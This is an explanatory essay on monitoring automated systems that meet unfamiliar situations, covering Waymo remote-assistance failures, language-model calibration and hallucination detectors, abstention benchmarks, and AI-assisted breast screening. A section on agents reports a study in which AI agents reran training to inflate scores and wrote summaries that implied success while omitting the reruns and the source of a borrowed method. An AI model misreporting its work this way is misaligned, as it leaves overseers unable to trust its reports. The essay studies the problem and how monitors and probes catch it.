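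Koopman blamed management. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, but that the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to regulate remote assistance and require backup staff for such failures. Koopman and Cummings both told Reuters that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. San Francisco's agencies similarly asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in joint exercises.

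Backup staff are expensive if they sit idle nearly all year, so it also matters how a company handles a queue it cannot clear. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived would not have been the fastest way to clear a street. An agent might first need to free the car at the front, or the one in an ambulance's path. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had created a system for prioritizing requests in this way.

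Another way to limit a queue is to put fewer cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. In the example above, removing 300 of the 1,000 cars early would have prevented the backlog. This is much harder at five o'clock than at noon, because the cars must reach a parking place without adding to the queue.

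A car's behavior while it waits for help matters at least as much as the length of the wait. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe even if nobody responds to its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo says that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection. On December 20, however, some cars that still appeared to be connected stood still at intersections while they waited for an answer. Smith argues that a car might not deserve the label "Level 4" if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. That label is for vehicles that can handle all driving within set limits without a person's help.

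### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. A Waymo car with no passengers, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and another car followed. Nobody was hurt.

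The monitor worked, in that the software stopped the car in the right place and sent a clear question about the one fact that mattered. It was daylight and the weather was clear, so poor visibility probably does not explain the wrong answer. The person answering also could not have accepted a machine's suggestion too readily, because the car had made none. The NTSB has not explained the error. The other cars driving past may have made the bus look as if it was not loading, but that is a guess.

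Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driver's license, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the agent's advice. The third question is the most useful, because neither the license nor the connection seems likely to be the main cause. The agent worked in Michigan, while the agents with foreign licenses work in the Philippines. Waymo gives a typical delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centers, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

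### Why the car could not reject the answer

Waymo and the other companies stress that their software can reject bad advice. This protects well against some errors. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the car's own sensors detect the cyclist and it can wait. Questions of fact, such as whether the bus's signals were active, are different. The car requests help with these when its own evidence is too weak to settle the answer, so it may not be able to detect a wrong one.

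It could still have given its own doubts some weight. In an invented example, the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the agent answers "No":

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12,

which is a probability of about 11% that the signals are active after all. If agents were right 99% of the time, it would still be about 2%. Those odds would be good enough for choosing between two lanes around some cones. They are poor odds for driving past a bus that children may be boarding, when the alternative is to wait a little longer.

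A sensible rule would therefore require more evidence for a "No", which is dangerous if wrong, than for a "Yes", which only makes the car wait briefly if wrong. One agent is enough for a "Yes", but a "No" could require a second. In the example, a second independent "No" from an agent who is right 95% of the time would lower the probability of active signals to about 0.6%. The actual improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same video may make the same mistake. The car could also wait until the bus moves.

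Second opinions take up agents' time, which ran out in San Francisco. Getting two answers to every request would halve the number of cars the agents could keep moving, so a second opinion makes sense only for the few questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone. Waymo measures its agents on accuracy and speed. Pressure to answer quickly is reasonable when the question is whether a car is clean, but it could do harm when the question is about a school bus.

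Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires more training. That may improve the agent, but it depends on someone noticing the mistake. In Austin, the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Most wrong answers probably leave no such record, so Waymo would have to recheck a random sample of answers to know how reliable its agents are. Its supervisors do review sampled cases, but the company has not published the error rate.

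### School buses after the software fix

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses, for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the problem to an update that the company distributed widely in September 2025. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software treated them as blocking the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behavior and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17.

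In those cases, the software made the mistake by itself, and the recall report describes no request for help. If a car requests help only when its software is uncertain, an agent has no chance to correct a confident mistake. In the January incident, the software was uncertain, and an agent's wrong answer resolved the uncertainty. A software update can fix the first kind of error, but it can't prevent an agent from misreading a video.

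Waymo said in December 2025 that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers are a low standard, since five of them passed the same stopped bus in Austin. The city's school district had also told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software.

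Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB is also investigating the January 12 incident and others in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, but it does not appear to have published a final finding.

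For each later incident, investigators will need to know whether the car requested help and what the agent answered. Waymo logs every exchange, so the information should exist. If most of the cars never requested help, the software was still too confident. If most of them did and received a wrong "No", making the software more cautious would only send more questions to agents who answer them incorrectly. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

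## Language models judging their own answers

Waymo's software requests human help when it is unsure about the road. Language models often have no such help available, so users ask the model itself whether its answer is right. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, points out that nothing in the lawyer's review could distinguish the invented cases from real ones. Court records show that the lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said it was.

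A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of writing, which rewards text that resembles the collection whether or not it is true. They then train it with examples and rewards to give useful answers.

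### Subtle shift in questions, facts and models

Rewording a question is the simplest subtle shift for a language model. This is covariate shift, because the input changes but the right answer stays the same. A contract with an unusual layout or a medical record full of one hospital's abbreviations is also a covariate shift. New facts cause concept shift. After an election, the right answer to "Who is the president?" may change, but a model trained before the election still gives the old one unless it searches the web.

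Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the text of each right answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that could rule out the wrong answers would still get the question right. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 for Llama 3.3. The smaller drop amounts to only six extra mistakes, but the larger one is hard to attribute to chance.

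In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly edited 279 competition mathematics problems, changing each as little as they could while making the original method of solution fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the edited problems. Some of that drop came because the new problems were harder, but the models also applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better on the same questions.

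A language model can also change while its users' questions stay the same, because the provider replaces it with a new version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Its accuracy was 84% in March 2023 and 51% in June, partly because the newer version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

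An update can make a model better overall but worse at one task. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the testing firm's general index but lost 14 points compared with GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software code, because it left out key facts more often. OpenAI announced that update, but when a provider changes a model silently, a business that built a product on it may learn of the change only from complaints.

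Such an update is a distribution shift for any monitor that engineers tuned on the old version, though not for the model itself, whose inputs have not changed. Suppose a company sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the model's stated confidence is below 80%. If the new version's stated confidence is slightly higher for every answer, reviewers see fewer cases, and the company may take this as an improvement.

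Bajaj classified 36 documented failures of AI systems and found that 53% were silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample includes only failures that became public, so the true share is probably higher.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

The way to estimate whether an answer is right that takes the least computation is to use the probabilities the model has already calculated. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%, the probability of the whole answer is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 68%.

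The probability a language model assigns to its answer mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability although they mean the same thing. Long answers also get low probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together, so twenty tokens at 95% each give about 36%.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided the wording problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for the largest models, and they improved when the model first saw several other answers it had produced to the same question. The largest models were also well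 calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly matters.

Later training can worsen this calibration. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the model's calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.7 percentage points before its second stage of training to 7.4 afterward. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons at length before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the last few tokens can have a probability close to 100% even if the first line of reasoning was wrong.

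The second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This requires no access to the model's internal numbers, but the percentage is itself just generated text. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, the leading models of the time had calibration errors of more than 70 points. Most of their answers were wrong, but they stated high confidence in them. The 70-point figure exaggerates the usual problem, because the exam includes only questions that leading models got wrong. Selecting photographs for failure made models look worse than usual on ImageNet-A too.

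Developers can train a model to state better percentages. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term penalizes a confidence that is too high or too low. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it states 95%, the average penalty is 0.36. The penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so bluffing doesn't pay.

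This lowered the calibration error to about 3 points on the type of question used in training, compared with 37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. On unfamiliar tasks the error was still about 20 points. This was much better than the alternative, but a user who relies on a stated confidence of 90% in a new field may be badly misled.

### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question disagree in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it as a way to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

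The software asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "It was in Lyon" and "Lyon, France" belong together in answer to a question about a city. "Lyon" and "France" do not, because being in France does not imply being in Lyon. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

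H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

In an invented example, someone asks a model where two inventors went to school:

| | First inventor | Second inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Different wordings among ten answers | 10 | 10 |
| Meanings | Lyon ten times | Lyon six times, Paris three times, Nice once |
| Entropy of the wordings | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.90 |

For the second inventor, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. The two questions look equally doubtful if we compare only the wordings of the answers, but the second has higher entropy when we compare their meanings. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer the first question and abstain on the second.

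Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the wordings and 0.70 for the true-or-false question from Kadavath's group. Semantic entropy needs no labeled examples, so it has no training set that new questions could differ from, although somebody still has to choose the threshold. Its main drawback is the extra computation, since the model must answer every question about ten times.

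The method detects wrong answers that vary, which are common when a model fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, but it cannot detect an error the model repeats every time. If the question is who holds an office that changed hands after the model's training, all ten answers may name the previous holder. The semantic entropy is then zero, the same as for a fact the model has right.

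Models can make consistent errors even when the facts have not changed. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model normally answered correctly, then made trivial changes to the prompt of the kind that occur in everyday use. Some of these changes produced wrong answers with high certainty, and the usual methods of detecting hallucinations worked less well on these errors than on others. An image classifier can make the same kind of confident error when shown a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

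### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an answer is right. If h is the list of numbers, the simplest kind of probe calculates

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Engineers collect thousands of answers, label them right or wrong, and fit w and b to the labels. The calculation then takes almost no time, and unlike semantic entropy it requires only one answer.

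In an early example, Kadavath and colleagues trained a language model to predict, before writing an answer, whether it would get a question right. It did well on trivia, the subject of its training questions. On other subjects, its predictions were still informative but poorly calibrated.

Later studies disagree about how well probes transfer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found strong signals of error in the internal activity around the tokens that state the answer. But probes trained on one set of questions often failed on another, which suggests models have no single internal sign of truth. Farquhar's group had also found that a classifier using internal activity got worse when the test questions came from a different source than the training questions.

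Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had a stronger model search the web to check the names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes on the results. On Llama 3.3, a probe reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although their training labels covered only names and similar details. The probes may have done better because their training data was broad and detailed, just as image classifiers did better with more subtypes of each category.

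Another way to improve transfer is to change what the probe predicts. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict the semantic entropy of a question instead of whether the answer was right. These probes transferred better to new subjects, and they can be used without generating ten answers. Like semantic entropy itself, they presumably miss errors that the model makes every time.

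A probe fits only one version of a model, and the provider has to retrain it after an update because the meaning of the model's internal numbers changes. Customers who use a model over the internet normally have no access to those numbers, so only the company that sells the model can monitor it this way.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The methods so far add a monitor to a model, but developers can instead train the model itself to abstain. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first gave a model a set of questions and recorded which ones it got wrong. They then trained it to express uncertainty on those questions and certainty on the rest. This behavior carried over to some extent to subjects outside the training set.

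Training a model for other skills can also weaken its ability to recognize questions it can't answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench*, using questions with no known answer, false premises or missing information. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Careful instructions helped, but a model that recognizes an unanswerable question only when told to look for one is of limited use as a monitor.

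The largest regular test of abstention is AA-Omniscience, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. It consists of hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or getting the answer partly right. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

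The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out most of the missing figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
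| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to Claude Fable 5.2's, so it must have been between about 65% and 79%. It therefore answered between about 12% and 20% of all questions incorrectly, far fewer than "59%" might suggest.

The most accurate model in the table has the highest hallucination rate. The rate measures only willingness to abstain, which is a separate ability from knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that often abstains and presumably doesn't know many of the answers, has one of the lowest rates in the firm's rankings, at 8%. A capable model also fails on fewer questions, and these may be ones where it has partial knowledge and a wrong answer seems likely to be right.

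"Guess" is an imprecise word for what happens in such cases. Claude Fable 5.2 attempted roughly 91 of every 100 questions and got 79 right, so about 87% of its answers were correct. A perfectly calibrated model that answered whenever it was more than 50% sure would also get some answers wrong, and could have a high hallucination rate. We can't tell from the hallucination rate alone whether a model is overconfident or taking sensible risks.

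Which model is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The net score treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right answer is good, and Claude Fable 5.2 wins easily. If a wrong answer is k times as bad as a right one is good, Fable's score is 79 − 12k and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 58 − 4.6k, so Carbon scores higher when k is above about 2.8. That is unlikely for a quiz, but Carbon is clearly safer for the lawyer's citations, where one invented case can bring a court penalty.

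The firm keeps some of the questions private. Across 86 models, the average net score on these differed from the score on the public questions by only 0.2 points, so the models had not simply memorized the published ones. This comparison does not cover every distribution shift, because the private questions come from the same source. Results also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort.

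### Why tests reward guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring teaches models to guess. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so guessing raises its expected score even when p is 1%. Since developers choose and tune models partly by their test scores, released models also learn to guess.

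An example in OpenAI's article on the study shows that accuracy scores can hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, and it almost never abstained. A version of GPT-5 was right on 22% of the questions and wrong on 26%, and it abstained on the other 52%.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for guessing is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is more than k / (1 + k):

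| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model that is good at judging itself could then follow whatever threshold the user sets. Artificial Analysis (2025) made much the same case against scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers when it launched its test, but added that attempts that might fail are useful for some work, such as writing new software. If the user can run the program to check whether it works, a bad attempt only wastes time.

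Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to rare facts as well as to scoring. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the training text only once. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after its first stage of training will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared only once. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model will get roughly 20% or more of them wrong. The model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but ordinary writing contains few examples of people declining to state a date.

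A developer can quickly change how often a model answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. OpenAI had evidently changed how often the model answered more than how much it knew. On a revised version of the test, Astra's rate was 50% and its successor's was 59%. A business that switched from one model to the other would have had to check its monitor again.

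Better scoring only gives a model an incentive to avoid errors. A student who cannot tell which of her answers are doubtful gains little from knowing the penalty for a wrong one, though she might answer fewer questions overall. Penalties work only if the model has some internal sign of its own errors, and those signs become less reliable when the questions differ from those it was trained on.

### Long tasks and the model's report on its own work

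Language models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, searching for information and editing files. Small error rates compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability s and nobody corrects mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. When s is 99%, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

Self-monitoring helps more in a multi-step task than in a single answer. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice an early misunderstanding can cause errors in every later step and in the agent's checks.

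In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether 14 models would correct identical errors placed in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, which suggests that the models could find the errors but did not start looking for them. These models had no reasoning training, and newer models check themselves more often.

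An agent's earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models made more mistakes when the record of their previous steps contained errors. Making the models larger did not help, but letting them reason before each step did. In effect, the agent creates its own distribution shift, because a record full of mistakes is unlike most of the text it learned from.

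People who assign a long task often read only the agent's final summary, which makes the summary a kind of monitor. The research group Epoch AI tested how trustworthy these summaries are. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment that gave two agents 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a training technique, then compared the results with a recent human method the agents had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's did not improve performance at all.

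Both agents wrote reports that implied success, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a useless technique's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's report mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The reports also described the techniques in detail without making clear that these had little effect or closely followed existing work.

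Both agents recognized in their working notes that reruns would inflate their scores, so calling this simple miscalibration would be too generous. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye consider it unclear how much was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Under all three explanations, the effect on someone who depends on the report is the same, because the summary left out information about the reruns that was in the notes.

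Knowing the answer in advance did not make the models' reports reliable. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data, but its report never mentioned the source. Claude Fable 5.1 presented a change that had contributed little to its score as its main new idea. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a separate trial of ordinary work at Epoch. None of the six models tested met the group's standard for an employee, so using the newest models' work unchecked would be risky there too.

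A program could do some of the checking. It can count training runs, rerun tests or look up a citation in a database, and its result does not depend on the model's opinion of its own work. The New York lawyer could have found the problem with one search of a legal database. This only works where the truth is on record, which it rarely is for judgments such as whether a research idea is new.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose a more general two-layer arrangement. The first layer flags unfamiliar inputs. Because an unfamiliar input may be harmless, the second layer shows a human operator what is happening inside the agent so that the operator can decide whether to step in. They have not tested the proposal, and it would be demanding for the operator, because an agent may take hundreds of steps in the time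 a person needs to understand one.

The second layer also requires a readable account of what the model is doing. Until recently, developers could often get one from the reasoning models write out before acting. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this written reasoning is becoming less informative because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

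Anthropic has therefore turned to monitors that use the model's internal activity, including tools that translate it into text. According to Lindsey, the company already runs such monitors on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. As with the simpler probes, engineers develop them on failures they already know about, and a new kind of mistake may look different inside the model. For now, anyone who relies on an agent's report has to check the files, logs and test results behind it, at least for a sample of tasks.

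## Breast screening where the model decides how many doctors look

In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, at least one radiologist read every image, and AI software decided which images a second radiologist would also read. Checking only a sample of an AI agent's work, by contrast, leaves the rest unread.

Many European programs have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, because a second reader finds cancers that the first one misses. This takes a lot of specialists' time, although the great majority of the women are healthy. Software that picked out the images most in need of a second reader could save much of that time. Its mistakes would also do limited harm, because one radiologist would still read any image it wrongly passed over.

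### The Swedish trial

The trial, known as MASAI, enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other group, software first gave each exam a risk score. One radiologist then read the exams with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

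Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in The Lancet in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of cancers are calculated from the published rates.

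| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which is 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without it. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall for further tests. Specificity was the same in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms.

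Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction, which the trial does not support.

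The higher sensitivity came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is somewhat reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to be harmless.

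According to Sánchez, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had already found that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Standard reading takes two reads per exam, so a 44% cut leaves about 1.1 reads per exam, which means roughly one exam in nine had a second reader.

The trial does not show that AI can safely read mammograms alone, because a person still read every image. It also cannot separate the effect of sorting the exams from the effect of the software's help to radiologists. But sorting can only reduce the number of readers, so radiologists probably found the extra cancers because of the software's help.

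MASAI tested one AI product in one country. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women in Germany and found a detection rate 17.6% higher with AI support. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women screened with and without it may have differed in ways that random assignment prevents.

### When to pass a case to a person

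A more ambitious system would decide some cases without any human reader. It would need a rule for deferral, and the usual one compares expected costs. The system should pass a case to a person when

p × C > r + h × C,

where p is the chance that the model is wrong, h is the chance that the person is wrong, C is the cost of an error and r is the cost of a review.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a review counts as a loss of 1, and human reviewers are wrong 1% of the time. A review then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. If the model decides alone, the expected loss is 100 × p, where p is its probability of error, so it should keep only the cases in which p is below 2%.

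The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is about right. An overconfident model might put its risk of error at 1.5% in cases where the true risk is 6%. Since 1.5% is below the threshold, it keeps them:

| Per 1,000 such cases | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model's estimate implies | 15 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| What happens when the model keeps them | 60 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
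| What would happen if people reviewed them | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Keeping the cases seemed to save 500 but costs an extra 4,000. The opposite mistake costs an extra 500. If the true risk is 1.5% and the model estimates 6%, people review 1,000 cases unnecessarily, at a total cost of 2,000 instead of 1,500. With these costs, overconfidence is eight times as costly as underconfidence of the same size. Overconfidence is also the more common error on unfamiliar kinds of familiar things.

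The example also assumes radiologists are equally accurate on every case. If an image is so unclear that a radiologist would be wrong 8% of the time, the expected cost of a review is 9, and a model with a 6% risk of error should keep the case. A good deferral rule must therefore compare the model's error rate with the radiologist's on the same kind of case, and engineers can estimate both from past records.

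### Learning when to defer

The best-known system of this kind is Google's CoDoC. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works with an existing diagnostic AI that cannot be modified. CoDoC receives only the AI's score for an image, then either accepts the AI's decision or sends the image to radiologists, who read it without AI.

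To train it, engineers need past cases with three pieces of information: the AI's score, the radiologists' decision and the true diagnosis. From these, CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the radiologists were right at each score. The benefit of deferring at score z can be written as

λ × f₁(z) × (H₁ − A₁) + (1 − λ) × f₀(z) × (H₀ − A₀).

The first term covers women with cancer and the second covers women without it. In each term, f is the share of that group with scores near z, H is the radiologists' chance of being right at that score, and A is the AI's chance. The hospital chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to weigh finding cancers against avoiding false alarms. CoDoC defers wherever the total is above zero.

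In an invented example, the AI calls every exam in two ranges of scores normal, so it is wrong about all the cancers there and right about all the healthy women:

| Range of scores | Share of all cancers | Share of all healthy women | Cancers radiologists would find | Healthy women they would recall | Benefit of deferring (λ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.1% | 40% | 60% | 3% | −0.57 points |
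| Just below the AI's threshold | 10% | 3% | 60% | 10% | +2.85 points |

CoDoC would let the AI decide cases with very low scores, because radiologists would find almost no cancers among them and recall many healthy women. It would defer to radiologists on cases with scores just below the threshold.

Cancers are rare in screening, so these estimates often rest on a few dozen cases, and many rules fit the past records equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighboring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that searches for the best thresholds directly. The two did about equally well with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better at an American hospital that had only 26 cancers in its tuning data.

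On exams from 25,856 British women, CoDoC combined with double reading found as many cancers as double reading alone. It reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam. False alarms fell by 25%.

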